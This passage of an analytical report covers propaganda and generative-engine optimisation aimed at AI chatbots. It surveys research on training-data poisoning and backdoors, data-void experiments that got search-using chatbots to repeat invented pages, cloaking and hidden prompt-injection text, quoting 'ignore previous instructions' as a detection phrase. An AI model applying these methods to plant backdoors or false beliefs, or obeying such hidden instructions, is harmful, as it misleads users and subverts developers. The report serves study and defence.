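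A company that can't tell whether GEO increases its sales will eventually question the expense, but a government has no sales to compare with its spending. If each shaped answer were worth $0.50, Israel's $6 million contract with Clock Tower X would need 12 million of them to break even, assuming all the money had gone on influencing chatbots. But the client wasn't seeking revenue, and a slightly more favorable view of a war has no market price. An official who believes that a small shift in opinion could decide an election or preserve an alliance can justify almost any budget, even if the chance of success is tiny.

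The contractor also has a reason to report its output rather than its effect. Russia's Social Design Agency counted 200,000 web pages and set a monthly target for edited articles. Pages and articles are much easier to supply than evidence that a German voter changed their mind. The officials who hired it may not press for such evidence, since a poor result would reflect badly on them too.

Cheap text makes this tolerance easier to afford. The Pravda network has published about 17,300 articles a day in 2026. Translating them with a language model at the prices assumed above would cost between $8,000 and $205,000 a year if each were a thousand words long. Servers and staff would add to that, and the operators have published no accounts. But even $205,000 is small for a government. The network also reaches people directly and carries banned Russian media past EU sanctions. Its sponsors may think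 it worth the money for those purposes alone, and any influence on chatbots' answers would then cost them almost nothing extra.

### A contest that is hard to leave

When several companies buy GEO for the same question, they compete for a limited number of places in the answer. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this competition in *C-SEO Bench*. They gave language models a user's question with a set of product descriptions or web documents, then rewrote some of the documents to make them more appealing. They measured how many places each rewritten document rose in the model's citation order.

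Most rewriting had little effect. Only three of 54 tests on GPT-4o mini showed a statistically significant improvement, and none on Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The most effective method put a short summary for language models at the top of the document. When only one retailer used this method, that retailer's product rose an average of 0.36 places. Moving an unchanged retail document to the start of the material given to the model raised it 2.77 places. These are old models, but the comparison helps explain why agencies spend more on placement than on writing.

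The gains shrank steadily as more of the competing documents used the same method, and they approached zero when all of them did. This is expected, because a document can move up the list only if another moves down. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) used two newer models and measured how much of an answer drew on each page, giving more weight to text near the beginning. It found that pages that hadn't been rewritten lost visibility when their competitors' pages had been. When 80% of competitors were rewriting, even pages rewritten with a single technique did worse than an untouched page had done before anyone started.

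Companies can therefore lose money by stopping, even when the competition leaves them all poorer. Suppose that two equally good wristband makers share $3,000 of profit a quarter from chatbot recommendations, and that a $520 subscription would raise one maker's share to 70% if the other didn't subscribe. If neither subscribes, each earns $1,500. If only one subscribes, it earns $1,580 after the fee and the other earns $900. If both subscribe, they split the profit equally again and each keeps $980 after the fee. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each maker earns more by subscribing whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither subscribed.

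The same two makers could escape this contest if they dealt with each other quarter after quarter and could see what the other was doing. A maker that broke an agreement would gain $80 once, then lose $520 every quarter in a permanent contest. But in practice a market has many sellers, new ones keep arriving, and it is rarely clear who paid for an anonymous article. The operator of the Liqing system described much the same problem when he said that businesses wanted their competitors to stop while they themselves carried on.

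Research supports only part of this account. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Nestaas and colleagues in which companies that attacked one another's rankings ended up in a prisoner's dilemma. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, states that those attacks interfere with one another but don't establish where competition on the real web will settle. It also cites a theoretical model by Hu of when repeated play could lead attackers to cooperate. Nobody seems to have followed a real group of competitors through several years of buying GEO, which would be a much better test.

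### Charging the crawlers

Some publishers want to earn money directly from machine readers. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system in which a site owner sets a price for each request. An AI crawler that requests a page either agrees to pay and receives it, or gets a "402 Payment Required" response that includes the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), the service was still in private beta in December 2025, but Cloudflare had added a list of participating sites that approved crawlers could consult.

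Payment per crawl seems open to an obvious abuse. Somebody could generate millions of pages and charge crawlers to fetch them, whether or not any answer used them. The extreme case would be a decoy maze that charged for every page.

The income per page would probably be small, judging by the best available figures. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) examined the crawler traffic of HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. AI crawlers fetched the median article five times in 30 days, while the most popular tenth of articles received 42% of all requests. The site didn't charge for crawling, so the researchers assumed that crawlers would pay $0.02 for the median article. They noted that transaction data didn't yet exist for most publishers.

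If crawler operators paid $0.02 for each of those fetches, the median article would earn ten cents a month. All 8,939 articles in the sample would earn about $1,600 a month, which wouldn't support a newsroom but would easily cover the cost of text at three cents an article. A million generated pages that attracted as many paid fetches as HardwareLuxx's median article would earn $100,000 a month.

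That last condition is very unlikely to hold. HardwareLuxx is an established site with original hardware tests, and crawlers were reading it for free. A company that had to pay would have good reason to set a spending limit, avoid unknown sites and stop after a few worthless pages. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI search affects publishers, argues that a price indicates quality only if the buyer can estimate what the content is worth and refuses to pay more. The risk of paying for worthless pages is greatest when a crawler pays automatically and the content is checked later.

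No one is known to have made pages to collect crawl fees. That is weak evidence that the scheme wouldn't work, since few sites have been able to charge. In July, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) introduced a broader service for charging automated visitors, with a waiting list. The service was still in closed beta on 1 October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). In Britain, 31 publishers have instead added terms to robots.txt that claim £500 from anyone who reuses an article without paying. None had collected from OpenAI when the Search Engine Journal essay appeared.

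Cloudflare now regards crawling as "a crude measure of value". Conroy points out that a crawler may fetch a page once and an AI system may then cite it in thousands of answers, or a crawler may fetch it repeatedly and no system may ever use it. More than half of the requests from well-behaved crawlers go to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, and a site that charged for each request would be paid for these too. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. These hints should reduce wasted requests as long as sites can't pass off trivial edits as meaningful changes.

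The replacement pays publishers when an AI company uses their work. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced the beta on 30 September, with AI companies reporting each use and Cloudflare handling the bills. One partner, the search company Ceramic, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results. Paying for use removes the reward for a maze that no answer uses. But it strengthens the incentive to get into answers, because a company that places a false product review could now collect a fee as well as a sale. Ceramic's program also shows publishers which queries bring up their pages, which would help both honest editors and spammers. Publishers have to rely on the AI companies to report use accurately.

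A stronger justification for fees is to keep good publishers from leaving the open web. *When Search Eats the Web* models publishers that can either leave their pages open and earn money from the visits that AI answers haven't replaced, or close them to crawlers and earn money in another way. Closing has a fixed cost, so the best publishers, who have the most to gain from it, leave first. In one illustration with invented numbers, they begin to close when AI answers replace 70% of visits, and the open collection of pages collapses at about 74%.

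Every publisher in that model earns its income from visits or from closed access. A publisher that profits from influencing AI answers would gain as people rely more on those answers, and would have no reason to close its pages. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI training crawlers from pages with advertisements, a change announced in July (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). A newspaper that depends on advertising may keep that setting or ask for a fee, while a propagandist would let every crawler in for free.

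## Does it reach training data and change AI answers?

Propaganda from the Pravda network has reached at least one archive that AI developers use for training. A DFRLab audit published in April 2026 found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site itself was growing even faster, judging by its sitemap.

Still, 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of one of the archive's monthly crawls. DFRLab nevertheless says they will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The page count alone can't establish this, because developers filter the archive before training on it. But a tiny share of the archive can be a large share of its pages on a minor subject, and DFRLab expects a stronger effect in languages with less training text.

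### What a model can recite

DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorized propaganda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a version of Meta's model that only continues the text it is given. The researchers chose a base model because the training that turns it into a chatbot hides much of what it has memorized. They entered the opening sentence of a known article and compared the model's continuation with the original.

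The model reproduced one RT article almost word for word. RT had published it in January 2023 to promote a Kremlin falsehood about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. The researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any articles from RRN, a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. They also failed with the articles on Glassbridge's sites, which Common Crawl had saved as empty pages.

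Repetition may explain why the RT article succeeded, since models memorize a text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. RRN's 10,000 pages may have been mostly different articles with a few copies each, or Meta's filters may have removed the whole site. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The recitation test also wouldn't work on the Pravda network, which published most of its articles after Llama's training cutoff. A model may have learned from an article that it can't recite, and it may have picked up the RT article from copies on other sites. A model that can continue a conspiracy theory from its first sentence may still say it is false when asked about it. DFRLab therefore has good evidence that propaganda can get past a large developer's filters, but no evidence that it changed a chatbot's answers.

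### The 250-document result

DFRLab argues that a small amount of propaganda might be enough, citing a finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model. The finding is sound, but it concerns a different kind of attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

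The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but 100 documents didn't reliably produce gibberish in any of them.

The amount of clean text made little difference. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they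 poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to train a finished model further.

However, the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior.

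### Why a belief is harder to plant

If a trigger phrase is rare enough, no ordinary document teaches the model a different response to it, so adding clean text does little to weaken the effect. This is probably why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. A political claim lacks this advantage. A false claim about a well-known war has to compete with every accurate account of the same events, and the model has to repeat it in response to normal questions that contain no trigger phrase.

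Training on false documents can change what a model treats as true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on misinformation collected from Facebook, and the false relationship it described affected any answer the models gave on the subject.

Making a model believe a falsehood seems to take many more than 250 documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to agree with an implanted falsehood after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible claims needed more. The documents also had to be varied. When the number of different documents was cut from 40,000 to 2,000 with the amount of training held constant, one model's measured belief in an implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. Republishing one article on twenty sites may therefore do more to help a model recite it than to make the model believe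 it.

Adding more documents also brings diminishing gains. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test of 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

These experiments trained existing models on concentrated false text, whereas propaganda on the web is scattered among trillions of words about other things. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer to the competition between true and false accounts. It varied the share of false statements about the same facts, for example from 10% to 100% of the additional training text. The 100% case resembles a data void. If the share of false statements about a subject matters more than their total number, obscure subjects will be the easiest to target through training data as well.

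Getting documents into the training data is a separate obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. The researchers combined estimates for each stage and put the chance that such a comment reaches a training dataset at 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 192,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. Getting 2,000 to 10,000 documents in would require posting on 1.5 million to 7.7 million pages.

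The Pravda network has published 15 million articles, so a state-backed operation could reach those numbers. But the network's articles cover a vast number of stories, and a developer can exclude a known propaganda site far more easily than comments scattered across the web. Anthropic also sees access to the training data as the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include a particular page could simply make that page longer.

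### Four audits of AI answers

Chatbots can also pick up propaganda through retrieval. In tests by several groups, the share of chatbot answers that repeated Russian falsehoods ranged from 5% to 70%.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test the next month and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

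Later audits looked beyond the Pravda network. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The United States and the EU have sanctioned the foundation. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses websites for disinformation, reported the highest rates so far.

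| Audit | AI systems | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each in three wordings | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 | 13 prompts in English | 416 | 5% supported the claim; 8% linked to Pravda sites |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral | 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, in English, French and German | About 3,000 | 16.6% served the propaganda; another 30.9% didn't disclose the source's status |
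| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Claims from known data voids | 128 from each model | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |

These percentages don't show that the problem got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the audits tested different models on different subjects and counted different things as failures.

### How the questions shape the result

The 70% figures include answers that attribute a claim to its source and say it is unconfirmed, because GDI counts these as repeating the claim. For example, GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. In one test, Mistral said it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim.

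GDI also reports that Claude presented as true 28% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These rates are much closer to what most people would call being fooled. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of a similar fault, because its 33% figure combined claims that chatbots endorsed with claims that the chatbots had marked as disinformation.

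The Demos result depends just as much on the scoring. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was a sanctioned organization. The failure rate is therefore 17% if a missing warning doesn't count as a failure and 47% if it does. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that a further 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

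The choice of subjects can also raise or lower an audit's result. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five of their own that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The prompts about obscure stories produced 20 links to Pravda sites in 160 answers, NewsGuard's produced 14 in 160, and those about broad claims produced none in 96. If they had asked only about the broad claims, they would have found no links to Pravda. GDI, by contrast, asked only about subjects that mainstream media hadn't covered.

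The wording of a prompt also affects the answer. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested the effect of wording by asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Russian state-linked sources appeared in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions, but in almost a quarter of answers to questions meant to draw out pro-Russian views.

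Models do differ from each other, but the same model can also give different answers when asked again. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's verdicts on the same prompt differed in 17% of comparisons. The results of an audit that asks each question only once will therefore depend a good deal on chance.

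Mistral's models also did poorly in a 2026 benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which tested 60 models with neutral, biased and manipulative questions. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models took the top places. A Claude model scored the answers, which might have favored the Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its scoring.

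None of these audits measures how often people ask such questions, and only the AI companies have the data to do so. If one question in 100,000 (an invented figure) concerned an obscure falsehood and a chatbot presented a fifth of those falsehoods as true, a billion questions would produce 2,000 bad answers. That would be a small problem for the average user but possibly a serious one for a village or a person at the center of a false story.

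### Deliberate grooming or a lack of better sources

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than LLM grooming does. Links to Pravda appeared only when a question matched a story that few other sites carried. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They add that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies almost everything from pro-Kremlin sources.

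This evidence doesn't separate the "grooming" and "data void" explanations very well. Someone who floods the web to influence chatbots should also have the most success where there is little competition, and a network that copies thousands of articles a day will fill obscure gaps without looking for them. Both explanations can be true, because "grooming" describes what a publisher is trying to do and "data void" describes when it is likely to work. The study does support the narrower and more reassuring conclusion that these chatbots rarely sent people to Pravda for well-covered subjects.

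The study's details also suggest that Pravda wasn't the main reason for the wrong answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim backed it with a Pravda link. Judging by its reported error rate, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 wrong answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or agreed with the question.

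A small test by GDI suggests the same thing. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI rightly says that 34 answers are too few to show a difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot would have answered correctly if it hadn't found a particular site, since the same claim may be available elsewhere.

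*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), the Demos report, attributes its findings to retrieval. It says that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, and that 98% of the pages the researchers checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The links show that the models retrieved pages for at least some answers, but the blogger flyingpenguin objects that the test can't rule out that models remembered the claims from training. The blogger also found the text-extraction setting on Demos's own announcement and says that a standard WordPress plugin adds it. The post's tone is heated, but this second objection is strong, because a setting that a think tank uses on its own site is poor evidence of a Russian plan.

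OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. Both have a point, since a product may add its own searches and safeguards, but neither reply shows that the company's current product would have done better.

### One invented page

An experimenter can show that a web page changed an AI system's answer by inventing a claim, publishing it and asking the system about it. If the system repeats the claim, it can only have come from the experimenter's page. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain did this in early 2026 with an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking as fact, while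 Anthropic's Claude was not. A single case can't show how often the trick works.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better estimate. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, invented 56 data voids in business, health, law, politics and technology. Some were new terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones". Others revived an outdated term, renamed a familiar idea, suggested a conspiracy or attached a false detail to a recent event, such as a page explaining why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red. The researchers avoided dangerous claims and took the pages down afterward.

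Each data void got a single page of 700 to 1,000 words, written by ChatGPT and checked by two of the researchers. They published the pages at three levels of visibility:

- **High (20 pages):** a domain more than six years old, with backlinks and automatic indexing by Google.
- **Medium (21 pages):** new sites on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, which the researchers submitted to Google by hand.
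- **Low (15 pages):** new sites on the same service that the researchers left for search engines to discover.

Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content without a citation or only listed it as a source. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) counted as successes, including 144 that cited the page. The study cost $1,080.

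| AI system | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% (101 of 180) | 29% (55 of 189) | 0% (0 of 135) |

The success rate was 42.3% across the high- and medium-visibility pages. It was zero for the low-visibility pages, probably because the search systems hadn't found them. The medium-visibility pages used the same free host and differed mainly in that the researchers had told Google about them. A publisher can therefore get much of the benefit almost for free, although an established domain costs more and works better overall. The established domain had a very large advantage with Gemini but none with ChatGPT, perhaps because the two systems search in different ways.

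The type of data void also mattered, with false details about recent events turning up in answers most often and conspiracy claims least often. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the invented page, which described the jackets as coordinated political branding. None of the nine answers about governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas cited the invented page on that topic, though both pages were on the old domain. Breaking news may help because search systems favor recent pages, and a conspiratorial question may make the model more cautious, but the researchers couldn't confirm either explanation. They also tried one false claim about the heavily reported Jeffrey Epstein case, and it turned up in only one of nine answers.

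Users couldn't do much to protect themselves. The success rate was 28% for skeptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Using more of the false page's vocabulary in the question raised the rate to 38–39%, depending on the system, and someone who has just read a false story is likely to search for it in the story's own words.

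Skeptical questions had a clearer effect on warnings. Of the 149 answers that cited or used an invented page, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it. The share was 41% for skeptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. An answer with a warning still counted as a successful attack, so the 31% figure somewhat overstates the danger. On a stricter count, 109 of the 504 answers (22%) presented material from an invented page without any warning. That is close to the share of false claims that Claude presented as true in GDI's audit, although the subjects and scoring were different.

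The experiment covers only people who have already encountered the invented term or claim and want to learn more. The researchers didn't test whether a page about a fake supplement would appear when a parent asked which supplements are safe for children. The second stage of the Apollo-9 test suggests that this can happen, though that stage used many more articles.

### Which page features help

Before writing their pages, Guerra and colleagues studied what makes ChatGPT retrieve and cite a page in ordinary searches. They took 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions that require web searches and come with lists of relevant pages. ChatGPT's web interface showed which pages it had retrieved, including those it never cited. They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each of 15 page features while holding the others constant.

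The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means a feature was associated with twice the odds of retrieval or citation, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Page feature | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | No clear effect |
| Early summary | No clear effect | 1.32 |
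| Clear author, organization and date | 0.88 | No clear effect |
| Authoritative tone | No clear effect | 0.75 |
| Expert quotation | 0.87 | No clear effect |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Plain language | No clear effect | 0.53 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | No clear effect |
| Requests for passwords or other secrets | 0.43 | No clear effect |

ChatGPT apparently favored pages with concrete information but didn't favor polished ones. Some of the ratios may not reflect cause and effect, however. Fluent, plainly written pages may have been less likely to contain the obscure facts needed to answer BrowseComp questions. The results also come from only one AI system, in September and October 2025, and from questions that have right answers somewhere on the web.

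The researchers put the five most promising features (technical terms, statistics, citations, safety guidance and an early summary) into 46 of their 56 invented pages and left them out of the other ten. The features made no significant difference. The sample was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds of success, though not a smaller benefit. Each subject had only one page, so the AI system had hardly any alternative to use.

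## Can such content be recognised from the page and the site?

People who look for suspicious web content often merge four questions: whether AI wrote the text, whether it is false, whether several sites publish it under common direction, and whether the publisher intended it for machines. A page can have any combination of answers. Stripe wrote its plain-text documentation for machines, but it is accurate and published under Stripe's own name. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, used AI to give real news stories a partisan slant, but the security company Recorded Future (2024) found that it mainly targeted audiences in the United States, Britain and France.

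AI authorship is hard to define. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that most definitions cover translation and paraphrase as well as text generated from a simple prompt, while many detectors are trained on a much narrower range of text. If a TASS reporter writes an article and software translates it into Croatian, detectors may reasonably classify the translation differently.

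*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding search results that support Russian propaganda. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of them, because mainstream sites carry such material too. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed it.

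Some tools are designed to judge machine authorship and intent together. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for journalists that looks only for machine-generated text "intended for malicious purposes". But the detector works from sentences, which rarely reveal why somebody generated them.

Coordination leaves firmer evidence, such as shared servers, advertising codes and the dense linking among Pravda sites that *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) measured. Only the fourth question is about the audience, and outsiders have to infer its answer.

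### What Pravda's broken pages suggest

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the Pravda sites' main audience is automated, because the sites have no search function, scroll unreliably and are poorly formatted. The translation was also clumsy. An article on the site for Taiwan spelled BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian name, and the same mistake was common across the network. The project contrasted these flaws with RT's polished websites and argued that operators who wanted human readers would have spent money on design and marketing. It also cited the enormous volume of articles and the low traffic.

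A publisher that copies articles cheaply and doesn't care who reads them would leave the same flaws. Broken scrolling doesn't help crawlers, so a machine audience explains only why nobody fixed it, and indifference explains that just as well. Suppose an investigator initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and expects broken scrolling in 80% of networks built for machines and 70% of cheap, indifferent ones. Finding it would raise the probability of a machine audience from 50% to only 53%. Further flaws would add little evidence, because one neglected template could have produced them all.

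The comparison with RT is also weak, because RT is a state broadcaster with a large budget, while TigerWeb began as a small IT company running local news sites.

The group's argument from timing has a similar problem. The group dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report gives early 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) gives April 2022. These dates may refer to different parts of the network. In any case, the operators were running news aggregators long before chatbots became popular.

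Volume is also an ambiguous signal. The American Sunlight Project regards mass duplication as a way into training data, but acknowledges that it doesn't know whether developers remove duplicates. They usually do, so an operator who knew this and wanted to reach training data would reword the copies, while one who only wanted to fill websites would have no reason to.

The best evidence for the group's inference is that the operators left the scrolling broken while maintaining other parts of the sites. They moved the sites to a more uniform system of addresses and added English versions of most of the non-English ones. These changes seem to have created faulty addresses for the Hungarian, Japanese and Romanian sites, and the operators later redirected those addresses to working ones. The operators seem to have cared more about producing pages than pleasing readers, although only a person would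 click a language menu.

Better evidence would come from choices that help machines but not human readers, or the reverse. Researchers could compare how quickly the operators repair a broken sitemap, which mainly affects crawlers, and a broken menu, which mainly affects people. If both stayed broken for months, indifference would be the better explanation. Rewording articles to survive duplicate removal would suggest a machine audience, as would asking chatbots questions and then publishing more on the subjects where their answers could be changed. Internal documents like those leaked from the Social Design Agency would be stronger evidence still. Without such evidence, a machine audience is a reasonable guess about Pravda, but Pravda's design flaws do little to support that guess.

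A model developer may not need to establish a site's purpose before excluding it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, repeats the claim that the Pravda network's "apparent primary objective" is to flood training data. The model's developers excluded the network's sites along with other domains under EU sanctions, a decision that would make sense even if the claim were wrong.

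### Comparing what a browser and a crawler receive

If a site sends AI crawlers different text from what it shows people, somebody probably set it up that way, so the difference is better evidence of intent than a broken menu is. Chen, Chen and Karray built a system called PARALLAX to look for such differences (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026).

The system needs only a page's address and a list of the names that browsers and crawlers give when they request a page. It loads the page first as Chrome, then under the names of AI crawlers and other bots in random order, and finally as Chrome again, with a third Chrome visit at a random point in between. In the main test, only the name changes between visits, while everything else, including the software and the network connection, stays the same.

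PARALLAX then extracts the main text and compares the copies. Advertisements and headlines change between visits, so it uses the Chrome copies to measure how much the page changes by itself. It flags a crawler's copy only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that an ordinary Chrome visit would be flagged on no more than 1% of sites.

PARALLAX found 97% of the changes planted in 1,480 test pages, which were built from 40 real articles, and didn't flag any unaltered page. On real websites, the extra Chrome visit caused a false flag on 0.9% of sites, compared with 7.2% without allowing for normal changes.

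In an October 2026 run of the system on 4,705 popular sites, between 3.2% and 4.6% altered their content, depending on the AI crawler. But 2.9% also did so for a bot with a made-up name, so most of the differences were a response to bots in general. Some sites send crawlers a ready-built page because many crawlers don't run JavaScript, and others offer a Markdown copy.

Only four sites sent AI crawlers text addressed to AI systems that they did not send to browsers. Two served documentation for coding assistants, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI crawlers a page containing text sponsored by a bank, but left that text out for human visitors and Google's crawler. In this small sample, text meant only for AI was more often helpful than deceptive.

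The 97% figure probably overstates how well PARALLAX would recognize such text on real sites, because the planted messages used the same kinds of phrases that the system searches for. The researchers found three of the four real cases only by reading the differences manually.

PARALLAX also has to imitate AI crawlers, and a site can detect the imitation by checking the request's network address. Anthropic's own fetcher received 77% of the 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to an imitator using its name. A careful publisher could use the same check to show a deceptive page only to the real crawler.

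A more basic limitation is that the comparison finds only concealed content, and publishers show much machine-directed content to everyone. Of the 77 sites with text that matched the system's list of AI-directed phrases, 76 also served that text to ordinary browsers.

### Looking for hidden text

A site can also send everyone the same file but hide part of it from human readers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl for hidden and visible instructions to AI systems. They compiled 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and looked for them in each page's code and in the headers that a server sends with it.

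The researchers then grouped similar matches and judged whether the text was giving an AI system an instruction or only discussing one. They loaded the page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds and inspected the text to determine whether a person could see it. They counted it as hidden if, for example, it was tiny, off the screen, covered by something else or too close in color to the background.

The phrase search produced 27,860 matches, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 (43%) of them. Many false matches came from tutorials, source code, documentation and news articles about these attacks. The confirmed instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The real number must be higher, because the search missed any instruction worded differently. It would also miss a hidden product claim that didn't tell the AI system to do anything.

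Hidden text is good evidence that content is meant for machines, but it doesn't reliably indicate bad intent. The researchers added cases from two other sources, for a total of 15,387, and found that about 70% of instructions were in parts of the code that browsers don't display. More than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 1,521 were meant to promote something or otherwise manipulate a reputation. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes more selfish uses, including hidden requests in CVs to recommend the candidate.

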